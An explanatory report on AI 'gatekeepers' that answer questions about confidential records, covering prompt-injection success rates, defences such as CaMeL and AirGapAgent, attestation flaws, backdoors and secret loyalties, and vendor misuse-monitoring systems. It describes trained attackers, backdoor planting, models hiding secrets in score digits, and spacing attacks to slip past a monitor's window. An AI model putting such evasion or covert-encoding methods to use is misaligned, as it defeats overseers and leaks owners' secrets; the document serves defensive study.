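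Duddu and He's design adds to the exposure because the model scans the full archive for every query, and so reads any instructions planted there each time.

Developers have made progress against such attacks. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the attacks' success rates fell during 2025. In the same year, the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Gray Swan ran an exercise that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. Gray Swan later built a benchmark from attacks that had worked in its public competitions. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks designed to make an agent do something harmful, such as sending out private data or destroying files.

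Anthropic published results from this benchmark in its September 2026 system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the most resistant rival model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Nearly all the successes against Fable 5.1 came when the agent was controlling a screen. When it used tools through text, which is closer to how a gatekeeper would search an archive, no attack succeeded within fifteen attempts.

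The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

These results come from tests against fixed collections of known attacks, and a new collection can change them. The Decoder's article reports an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. After Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks, Anthropic's later system card reported 4.8% for the same model.

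Anthropic also reports tests with an attacker program that improves through practice. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, an early version of the program succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 56.87%. The stronger version succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on an extra safeguard that inspects material before the model acts on it, the success rate fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

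In all the stronger attacker's successes, the model that followed the planted instructions was Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that receives requests from Anthropic's system when a classifier suspects cyber misuse. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard against cyber misuse had therefore increased exposure to planted instructions, and anyone combining several protections around a gatekeeper should test for this kind of side effect.

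Anthropic calls this attacker highly permissive because a real one would usually not know the system's details and would risk detection with each attempt. An attested gatekeeper loses some of that protection because its software is published, so an attacker can train against a copy.

None of these tests covers the attack that would matter most to the inspector, a planted line that changes the gatekeeper's answer from "yes" to "no". The tests count harmful actions, such as forwarding a file. Changing an answer involves no such action, and the changed answer would look ordinary in the log.

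### How small failure rates add up

Suppose one hostile attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt is independent of the others. A person who makes three attempts a day for a year makes 1,095. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁰⁹⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. In general, if *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

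To keep the yearly chance of a failure below 1%, the gatekeeper would have to fail in fewer than one attempt in 109,000. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, so showing this would take about 327,000 tests without a failure. Five of Gray Swan's 7,124 benchmark runs on Fable 5.1 ended in a successful attack. Tests on this scale can distinguish a good model from a bad one, but they are too few to show that a gatekeeper would withstand years of hostile use.

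Repeated tests show that real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older Claude model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a screen without extra safeguards. Guo and colleagues ran each of their ordinary office tasks five times. The table compares the observed results with those expected from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent.

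| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, planted instructions | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, planted instructions | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, planted instructions on screen | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, honest office tasks | 32.5% | 5 | 86% | 46.0% |

In every case, repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because the formula uses an average success rate, which hides large differences between situations. If one gatekeeper in ten has a weakness that lets 1% of attempts through and the other nine never fail, the average success rate is still one in 1,000. But after 1,095 attempts the weak gatekeeper has almost certainly failed and the others haven't, so the chance that a given gatekeeper has failed is about 10%, not 67%. Owners usually won't know which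 kind they have, and if many of them use copies of the same model with the same setup, they may all have the weak kind.

Independence can also fail in the other direction, because attackers learn. The trained attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 rose about sixfold with better training, though the model and the scenarios stayed the same. In the extreme case, a team may fail for seven hours and then find a universal jailbreak, a method that works almost every time. After that, the formula is useless because *p* is no longer one in 1,000. Software updates and new records can also change *p*.

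The gatekeeper's operator can lower these numbers without improving the model by limiting how often each person can try. Allowing three attempts a week instead of three a day reduces the yearly chance from 67% to about 14%. But the limit works only if the operator also verifies identities, because someone with ten accounts gets ten times as many attempts.

The model shouldn't be responsible for verifying who is asking. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 as accepting claims of authorisation that it can't verify. (Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards.) Ordinary login software can easily check an inspector's identity, so the model never has to decide whether to believe someone who claims to be the chief inspector.

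Alarms may help most of all. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and the operator notices 1% of failed attempts and bars the person responsible. An attempt is then about ten times as likely to end the attack as to succeed, so the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or 9%, however long they keep trying. Even an alarm that misses 99% of failed attempts is therefore a large improvement, provided the barred person stays barred and the operator doesn't bar many honest inspectors by mistake. OpenAI similarly applies more conservative measures to accounts it assesses as higher risk.

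These measures do much less against planted instructions, because whoever wrote them isn't logged in, may have used an invented name, and can send another email tomorrow. The operator can quarantine suspicious records, but the plant can hardly stop receiving email.

### Defences that don't rely on the model's refusal

If the model might repeat whatever it reads, the safest approach is to show it less. AirGapAgent (Bagdasarian et al., 2024) does this with two models. The first reads the owner's data and the agreed task, and selects only what the task needs. The second talks to the outside party and receives only that selection, so no amount of persuasion can make it reveal a production figure that the first model left out.

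In a test by Bagdasarian and colleagues, an agent based on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private data, but only 45% after a single hostile message. With AirGapAgent, which gives the agent only the data its task requires, it protected 97%. Gemini Ultra is an old model, but limiting the agent's data in this way doesn't depend on which model is used.

This approach is less flexible. When an inspector asks about discharges, it is easy to select only the daily totals. When the inspector asks whether a manager knew about a leak, somebody has to search the emails for the relevant ones. If a model does this, it has to read the whole archive, where it may encounter a planted instruction. If the questioning takes an unexpected turn, the system also needs a new selection, and it can't simply let the recipient's messages determine what to include.

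Another approach is to check the draft answer before sending it. *Capable but Careless* tested a separate model that removed anything it judged inappropriate. Leakage across three agents fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of answers that still contained everything the task required fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter wasn't given the task, so it removed necessary details along with private ones. The monitor in Duddu and He's system damaged the answers far less, probably because it had a list of the exact items to protect. A gatekeeper's filter therefore needs the policy and the question as well as the answer, which takes more work to set up and again exposes the filter to the questioner's words.

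Shumailov and colleagues propose an output constraint, such as a filter that passes only "yes" or "no", which applies no matter what a user says to the model. They suggest defining the permitted outputs with a formal language (a precise rule for which strings of characters are valid), so a designer could also allow dates or numbers in a set range. Each addition makes the answers more useful but also lets a manipulated model leak more.

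The most thorough approach separates the decisions about what to do from the reading of untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed such a system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). At the plant it might handle the question about the managers like this:

1. A planning model sees the question but none of the emails. It writes a short program: search for emails about the solvent line, decide whether each one shows that a manager knew of a leak, and report the earliest date.
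2. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step requires reading an email, the software passes the email to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value such as a date.
3. The software attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may receive it.
4. Before anything leaves, the software compares the label with the policy and blocks the disclosure if they don't match.

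An instruction in an email to forward the whole archive has no effect, because the model that reads the email can't forward anything and the program has no forwarding step. This protection doesn't depend on the second model detecting the attack. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. This loss is modest and much smaller than that from the output filter.

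FIDES, which researchers at Microsoft described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also labels data and enforces rules outside the model. Its labels track how confidential a piece of data is and whether it came from a trusted source. Its planner can store an untrusted email in a variable without reading it, then have an isolated model extract one limited fact, such as a yes or no. The researchers report that FIDES could complete a broad range of AgentDojo tasks with security guarantees. Both systems have more difficulty with tasks where the right next step depends on what an untrusted document contains, because they are designed to prevent such content from influencing what the agent does.

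Neither system fully solves the gatekeeper's problem. Both assume that the person giving the task is trusted and that the danger comes from the documents. A gatekeeper's recipient may be hostile, so the designers would have to let the recipient choose only among approved programs, or check each new program against the policy before running it. An answer based on confidential emails also inherits their label, so a strict system would block it. Someone has to write an exception, for example that one date may go to the inspector, and information can then leak through that exception. A planted line can still make the reading model return the wrong date, because the system limits where information goes but doesn't ensure that it is correct.

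Huang and colleagues mention another variant, a pair of firewalls that transform incoming and outgoing messages. Its designers found that it reduced both successful attacks and disclosures of private data while maintaining the quality of the agent's work. Like the output filter, it relies on learned components, so its protection is also known only from measured rates.

### Which uses can tolerate the remaining failures

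Whether a gatekeeper is good enough depends on how much harm one leak would do and who is trying to cause it. A determined attacker had a 9% chance of ever succeeding against a model with the alarm described above. If a competitor learning last March's production figure would cost the company 20,000 dollars, the expected loss would be 1,800 dollars. The company might well pay an accountant more than that to answer the same questions. But no realistic saving would justify a 9% chance of leaking a warhead design.

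AI gatekeepers are best suited to uses with few recipients, all of them identified and afraid of losing access. An inspector who tried to trick the gatekeeper, for example, would risk their career to learn a production figure. A leak also does less harm if the secret loses value quickly, as a production schedule does, or if the recipient, like the auditor in Gooen's example, could lawfully see the records anyway.

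An open-ended service for strangers is much harder to defend, because anyone can open an account, many can work together, and a ban does little to deter them. A gatekeeper could still give fixed answers to fixed questions, since a manipulated model could at worst give the wrong one. Free-text answers to strangers about valuable secrets are the hardest to justify. Given the misjudgement figures, a gatekeeper that gave such answers would probably leak even without an attack.

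Some records don't belong in a gatekeeper, such as the passwords that Gooen's basic version left out. The name of the plant worker who reported the leak would be another. The gatekeeper doesn't need the name to answer the inspector's questions about discharges and managers, and a single disclosure could get the worker fired. If the name is left out, the model can't be tricked into revealing it.

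## Can the recipient believe what the gatekeeper says?

A gatekeeper that never leaks can still give false answers. When the inspector at the chemical plant asks whether the solvent discharge went over 50 kilograms on any day in March, and the gatekeeper answers "no", the inspector isn't allowed to see the records that would confirm the answer.

When an inspector asks whether a company committed a violation, a "yes" is easier to believe than a "no". The gatekeeper can release the one reading that shows the violation, and the company has every reason to point out a mistake. A "no" covers all the records, so the inspector can rely on it only if the records are authentic and complete, the agreed software ran, and the model read the records correctly and reported truthfully.

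Suppose the plant discharged 62 kilograms on 9 March, recorded in two shift reports as 35 and 27. The table shows how the gatekeeper could still answer "no" when only one condition fails.

| Condition that fails | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Authentic records | A manager changed 27 to 7 before depositing the report, so the total came to 42. |
| Complete records | The manager deposited only the report for 35 kilograms. |
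| Agreed software | The operator ran a program that always answers "no". |
| Accurate and truthful model | The model overlooked one report, or somebody had trained it to favour this company. |

An imperfect gatekeeper can still be informative. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that the plant broke the limit, and the gatekeeper always clears a plant that kept to it. If the gatekeeper also wrongly clears one violator in ten, learning that the plant was cleared lowers the inspector's estimate from 20% to about 2.4%. But a company that broke the limit has the most reason to tamper with the records. If tampering gets violators cleared half the time, the estimate falls only to about 11%.

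### Records from a source the owner doesn't control

If the plant's flow meter numbers its readings as well as signing them, a deleted reading leaves a gap in the numbering. But someone could still run clean water past the sensor, and the meter would sign the false readings. The inspector therefore needs a seal on the meter and an occasional visit to test it.

Invoices and bank statements usually carry no signature that an outsider can check, and the company could edit its copies. Breckenridge and colleagues designed *πCreds* so that the system fetches such documents itself:

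1. The owner gives a trusted execution environment (TEE) the login details for an approved source, such as a bank or an email provider.
2. A program inside the TEE, called an oracle, logs in over an ordinary encrypted web connection and downloads the documents. The bank doesn't have to change anything or even know about the system.
3. A language model in the TEE reads the documents under a published prompt.
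4. The TEE signs the model's conclusion, together with the prompt and the list of sources.

In one example, the model reads somebody's bank transactions and the emails containing the word "payroll", then certifies that the person has had stable employment income for over a year. A landlord could check the signature without seeing the transactions. For the chemical plant, the oracle could fetch solvent invoices from the supplier's website.

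An oracle can't establish that its source is right. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches New York's weather from a particular website. The oracle ensures the report came from that site, but not that it is raining in New York. *πCreds* also assumes that the sources don't help the owner cheat, which might be false if the company owns its supplier.

The owner can also change what an honest source records. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this with a credential that rates a person's knowledge of electronics from 0 to 10, based on their Amazon purchases. The simulated cheats couldn't edit their purchase histories, but they could add to them by buying more. Each history had 20 purchases, costing 550 dollars on average. The researchers measured error as the distance from a rating to the nearest of three leading models' ratings. Without cheating, a small Qwen model was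 off by 0.45 points. The error rose to 1.24 points after 20 dollars of well-chosen purchases and 1.75 after 100 dollars. When the cheats could insert any text they liked, they could move the rating as far as they wanted without spending anything.

Authentication therefore makes lying cost money, but 20 dollars would not deter a company facing a large fine from paying for a few misleading invoices. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest counting only transactions older than some cut-off, so that a cheat has to plan ahead. A gatekeeper could similarly give more weight to records from before anyone knew of an investigation.

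### The second set of books

No proof about the deposited records can show that there are no others. If one company deposits all its records, and another deposits identical records but keeps a second set of books hidden, the gatekeeper receives the same input from both and produces the same answers, signatures and proofs. Better cryptography can't help, because nothing the recipient receives depends on the hidden books.

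A credential from *πCreds* lists its sources, so a landlord can see that an applicant's second bank account is missing, but only if the landlord already knows that the account exists.

Outsiders' records can make omissions harder to hide. Suppose a supplier's records show that the plant bought 10,000 kilograms of solvent last quarter. Customers' records show that 8,100 kilograms left in products, a waste contractor collected 1,500, and the discharge log accounts for 150. Evaporation, measuring errors and secret discharges could account for the remaining 250. If the gap is usually about 250, the inspector learns little, but a gap of 2,000 would need explaining. To hide it, the company would have to falsify records that other firms hold, or persuade those firms to help.

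Such checks work best against large omissions. The plant exceeded its limit by 12 kilograms on 9 March, which is too little to distinguish from the ordinary gap. A water sample taken downstream that day might reveal the excess, much as satellites and inspectors can reveal a missile that a state did not declare.

People are another outside source of evidence, because someone has to keep the false records and will know about them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes up to six redundant layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI, some of them based on personnel, such as whistleblower programmes. According to the paper, the personnel-based layers would offer some assurance with little preparation, whereas the technical layers still need research and infrastructure before states could have confidence in them.

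The company could also sign a list of every system that holds discharge data, with penalties for leaving one out. An inspector who found an unlisted system would then no longer need to argue about whether the omission was an oversight, though the list would not help the inspector find it.

### What a chip maker's signature is worth

A TEE's signature on an answer prevents the operator from quietly substituting a program that always answers "no", if someone has read the agreed code and the hardware keeps its signing key secret.

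If the code is a trade secret, the inspector can't read it. *πCreds* partly solves this by having a language model inside a TEE audit the code and certify its findings along with the code's fingerprint. The inspector then checks that the running service has the same fingerprint, but now has to trust the auditing model. In a demonstration on a toy web server, the audit found a password-like key written into the code and a flaw that would let attackers tamper with database queries.

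The signature also depends on several companies. Breckenridge and colleagues ran their prototype on Intel and Nvidia hardware in Google's cloud, where Google, rather than Intel, signs the attestation. They also used Google's build service to link the running program to its public source code, so a recipient who distrusts Google would have little reason to accept the result.

In 2025 researchers showed that these signatures can fail. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that an attack called TEE.fail defeated the latest protections from all three major chip makers, though it required physical access to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the attackers forged an attestation with nonsensical contents, which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.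 An inspector who received such a forgery could not tell that anything was wrong.

The manufacturers replied that they had never claimed their products could withstand such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats them as out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for the same reason. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that the company released extra protections against a different physical attack in December 2025, though AMD maintained that this attack was also outside the product's threat model.

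Schneier on Security objects that secure enclaves are supposed to keep out exactly the people who have physical access. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where researchers developed a related attack, says the weakness is in the hardware design and can't easily be fixed. The university says attackers might reach the machines through maintenance staff or government surveillance.

If the company runs the gatekeeper in its own server room, the people with physical access to the machine have the most to gain from a forged "no". Intel (2025) advises anyone relying on an attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected, and notes that an owner can prove which machines it controls. The inspector could therefore accept attestations only from machines in a guarded data centre that the company can't enter. This again requires some trust in an intermediary, but the data centre's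 operator only has to guard the machine and doesn't need to read the records.

Physical security isn't always enough. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw, presented at a 2026 security conference, that could let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports without physical access. Software updates can fix some such flaws, but an answer signed by a compromised machine still looks valid after the update. A careful recipient would refuse attestations from outdated systems and ask important questions again after a serious flaw became public.

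Rival states have a harder problem, because they may distrust the manufacturer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that both sides would trust. Each side would need confidence that nobody along the supply chain, from chip designers to memory makers, had planted a vulnerability, and it is unclear what would provide it. Processors with open designs exist, but they are far slower than leading AI chips. Developing a solution might take years of joint work.

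*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that AI chips include an open-source mechanism, which all parties could audit, to act as the trusted third party. Rivals might trust such a mechanism more if they had developed it together, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests. But auditing the design doesn't show that the factory followed it, so each side would also want to examine finished chips.

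### Accuracy over thousands of records

Even with authentic, complete records and the agreed software, the model can overlook something. Models can usually find a stated fact in a long text, but they do worse when the answer depends on many records. In November 2025, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues found in *Oolong* that leading models struggled to classify many items and combine the results, even in texts of moderate length. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that one Qwen model answered 92.6% of such questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of documents, but 59.6% with 200,000.

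In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), reasoning step by step before answering raised models' accuracy on a counting task by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 comparisons, but accuracy still fell when the text was longer and contained more items to count. Small failure rates add up, as they do over repeated attacks. If a model had an independent 1% chance of miscounting each item, it would count 20 items correctly about 82% of the time, but 300 items only about 5% of the time.

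Errors add up differently when the gatekeeper searches for any violation at all. If only one email shows that a manager knew about the leak, the chance of a false "no" is the chance of misjudging that email, no matter how many others there are. But the number of false alarms grows with the size of the archive. A model that wrongly flags one innocent email in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms in an archive of 100,000, and someone would have to check them before the gatekeeper accused anybody. Adjusting the model to raise fewer false alarms would probably make it miss more violations.

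The closest test to a gatekeeper's work is *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 362 questions about 9,664 real workplace documents. To answer each question, an agent has to work out a number from several files that may use different terms and units. The best of eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 59.4% correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 54.7%. One of the most common errors was skipping a document that the answer depended on. An agent that skips the shift report for 27 kilograms will honestly report that it found no violation.

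AGORA exaggerates how often models fail, because its designers discarded questions that three test models had all answered correctly. Two other models solved 92% and 95% of a sample of the discarded questions. But Anthropic's newer models have had similar trouble with demanding document work. According to a reader's list of results from Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card*, Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% on OfficeQA Pro, a related benchmark built from US Treasury bulletins. On a legal benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 met 92% of the criteria on average but all of them in only 17% of the tasks, which matters because one missed item can make a "no" answer false.

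Designers can reduce these errors by having the model judge each record separately while ordinary software keeps the tally. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested a version of this on 174 tasks. Models that read all the original records got at most 43% right. Models given a prepared summary of the counts and groupings did better, even when the original records would have fit in their memory. Duddu and He's slow full scan also prevents records from being skipped.

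The inspector can estimate how often the model misses violations by adding invented ones to a copy of the archive and counting how many the model finds. If it finds 95 of 100, the miss rate is roughly 5%, at least for violations that resemble the invented ones.

### Planted behaviour and hidden loyalties

A miss rate measured in tests is weak evidence about a model that somebody has trained to behave differently in one particular case. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish three kinds of planted behaviour. A general political bias is fairly easy to detect in ordinary tests. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a trigger is present, such as a particular phrase. A secret loyalty makes the model work towards somebody's interests in many situations, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models were not capable of the most sophisticated loyalties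 but might be soon.

Backdoors are already practical. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A dishonest owner could exploit a backdoor by putting the trigger in the records that the model reads, many of which the owner writes. Attestation wouldn't help if both sides had agreed on a compromised model, since its fingerprint would match the one they expected.

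A model can favour somebody in ways users don't expect, even without a plot. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a leading deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

The inspector therefore wants to check whether the model favors the company, and the company wants to check whether it leaks secrets to the inspector. Suppose the environmental agency supplies a model, fine-tuned on past cases, that gives each plant a compliance score from 0 to 100. The agency could train it to end the score in 0 if the plant has spare capacity and in 5 if it doesn't. Every score would look reasonable, but the last digit would reveal a trade secret.

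Breckenridge and colleagues tried this with the purchase histories, training a model to hide the buyer's gender in the last digit of its score. When the score had to stay within five points of the honest one, an observer could recover the gender 55–65% of the time, not much better than guessing. Without that limit, the figure was 97–100%. They expect a model that also writes an explanation to leak more, because it can choose among many acceptable wordings, whereas a model that must correctly answer "yes" or "no" has no such choice.

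Inspection helps both sides but can't settle the matter. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat, and in 58% when it had the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

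Tools that examine the model's internal activity worked less well, so access to the weights gave the investigator no decisive advantage. A stronger investigator would probably find more, but even the most effective tools helped little with the models that Sheshadri and colleagues made hardest to audit. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as open questions whether secret loyalties can be detected through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and whether they can be removed.

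An inspector at the plant has the advantage of knowing whom the model might favour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors found more hidden loyalties when they knew the beneficiary, though still few, and that checking the training data worked better. But developers often keep their training data private. A developer could use the zero-knowledge methods in South's *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025) to prove some facts about a private model, such as its score on a test, without revealing the model. A model with a high score could still have a backdoor that the test never triggered.

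Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted the model for backdoors before it sees any records, and they add continuous monitoring. Another precaution is to run several models from unrelated developers and investigate if any of them reports a violation. A company would then have to compromise every model to hide a violation. If three models each missed 10% of violations independently, all three would miss a given violation only 0.1% of the time. The real figure would be higher because models tend to make mistakes on the same records, and three models also produce more false alarms than one.

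### Would a human auditor do better?

Defenders of gatekeepers can reply that regulators already rely on human auditors, who also work from possibly false or incomplete records, make mistakes, and may want to please the company that pays them. This reply is stronger for some conditions than for others.

An AI gatekeeper compares best with a human auditor when checking whether records are authentic. A well-forged log can deceive a person as easily as a model, and software can check the signature on every reading, which no person would do by hand. But a human auditor can phone a supplier or take a sample from a river.

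Auditors and gatekeepers can both miss evidence, but for different reasons. An auditor who samples 1,000 emails from an archive of 100,000 has only about a 5% chance of seeing any of five incriminating ones, while a gatekeeper can read them all. But a gatekeeper can't walk through the plant and notice a pipe that isn't on the drawings, or ask a worker why the pipe is warm.

The human equivalent of the software condition is knowing that the auditor followed the agreed procedure. Colleagues can review the auditor's working papers, but nobody can attest to what the auditor was thinking. An attested program gives better evidence as long as the hardware is sound. If the hardware is flawed, the same flaw may affect every gatekeeper that uses that chip, whereas auditors are unlikely to all become dishonest at the same time.

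On 40 questions from the AGORA benchmark, graduate researchers with a text editor and a search tool answered 82.5% correctly, and the best model answered 60%. The researchers weren't professional auditors, and the benchmark's designers had removed questions that models found easy, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work. A model also costs less and can reread the whole archive every night.

The reply is weakest on loyalty. An auditor's motives are often visible, because people know who pays the fee. Investigators can also examine an auditor's bank account and question them under oath, and a court can send a dishonest one to prison. None of this works on a model, and the person who planted the loyalty may be impossible to identify. A compromised model could also clear every company whose gatekeeper uses it, while a bribed auditor can clear only a few.

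The comparison with auditors is therefore a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty from a gatekeeper. But it doesn't justify cancelling the plant visits, because a visit can reveal a pipe that the records omit.

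## Compliance: reporting violations without handing over the records

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each began offering business customers a system that works much like a gatekeeper. Software scans a customer's conversations with an AI model for signs of serious misuse, such as a cyberattack, and reports what it finds without passing on the conversations. A bank can use the model on confidential files, and the software can still report it if an employee or a thief uses the bank's account to break into other companies.

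OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic calls its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In both, the customer owns the records, and the AI company writes the detection software and decides what counts as a violation. Both systems grew out of a dispute over whether AI companies should keep their business customers' data at all.

### The dispute over keeping records

Many business customers had an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as storing no prompts or responses after returning the answer. Safety software checked each exchange as it happened, and Anthropic kept the results but not the text.

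Some misuse is visible only across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question, but together they could suggest a planned break-in.

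Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker resubmits a prompt with small changes, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model complies. Software can't detect this pattern unless it keeps a record of earlier attempts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen password also look ordinary one at a time, so a monitor has to know how the account is normally used.

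On 9 June 2026 Anthropic therefore began keeping all prompts and outputs for 30 days on its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers with zero data retention had to give it up to use these models. By default no employee could read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could open those flagged by safety software. A tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless the software had flagged it or the law required otherwise. Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

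Regulated companies objected. As Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains, a bank that lets another firm store its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Many companies also work under rules about who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They were willing to have flagged conversations reviewed, but only by their own people with the right training and clearance.

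*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, also chose not to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed the puzzles. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic accepted that its rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

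OpenAI announced a few days later that it wouldn't follow.

### What OpenAI built

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's earlier safety software judged each interaction separately. The patterns include repeated attempts to get around safeguards, coordination between accounts, and an AI agent that carries on after somebody tells it to stop.

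Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consulting firm's summary of OpenAI's instructions to customers, describes how it handles the records:

1. A classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) refers an exchange for review, or a sampling rule picks it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner.
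3. OpenAI keeps an index entry that records where the exchange is, but no copy of it. If the customer manages its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't open the record.
4. If the automated review finds a problem, OpenAI sees the category of the alert and its severity.

The customer gets the full alert. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff don't get the conversation even then. The exception is images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI must report by law and keeps for a person to check.

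The first step may limit which patterns the system can find. If the later review works only from stored records, it can't connect exchanges that weren't stored. Suppose an attack consists of 200 harmless-looking exchanges, the classifier refers none of them, and the system samples one exchange in 100. It would store two on average, but about 40% of the time it would store fewer than two, leaving no pattern to find. The real sampling rate may be quite different, and a more sensitive classifier could refer anything remotely related to hacking, but the system would then store more of the customer's innocent conversations.

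OpenAI began rolling the system out in phases on 22 September, according to Convective, and OpenAI's developer documentation now lists it as an option. The documentation also describes two alternatives that customers may like less. OpenAI can, by written notice to a customer, make some models available only if it stores the content itself, in encrypted logs that people don't review unless the law requires it. It can also require an arrangement that lets its staff read conversations its classifiers flag, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A customer could therefore lose zero data retention for a particular model.

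### What Anthropic built

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers. The 30-day requirement remains, but the records can now stay in the customer's own cloud account, under its encryption keys and access rules. Help Net Security quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

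Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic didn't say how long the window is. An attacker who knew the length could space out the steps of an attack so that the software never analysed them together, for example by leaving 31 days between two steps if the window were 30 days.

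When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can feed the Safety Case into the tools they already use for other alarms without exposing confidential text to more people. To find out what happened, the team would look up the conversations in the customer's own storage.

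Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, and did without the long-term monitoring of those customers that it had called essential only weeks before. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system had entered public beta by 24 November. It was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft's cloud was due to follow. When customers buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.

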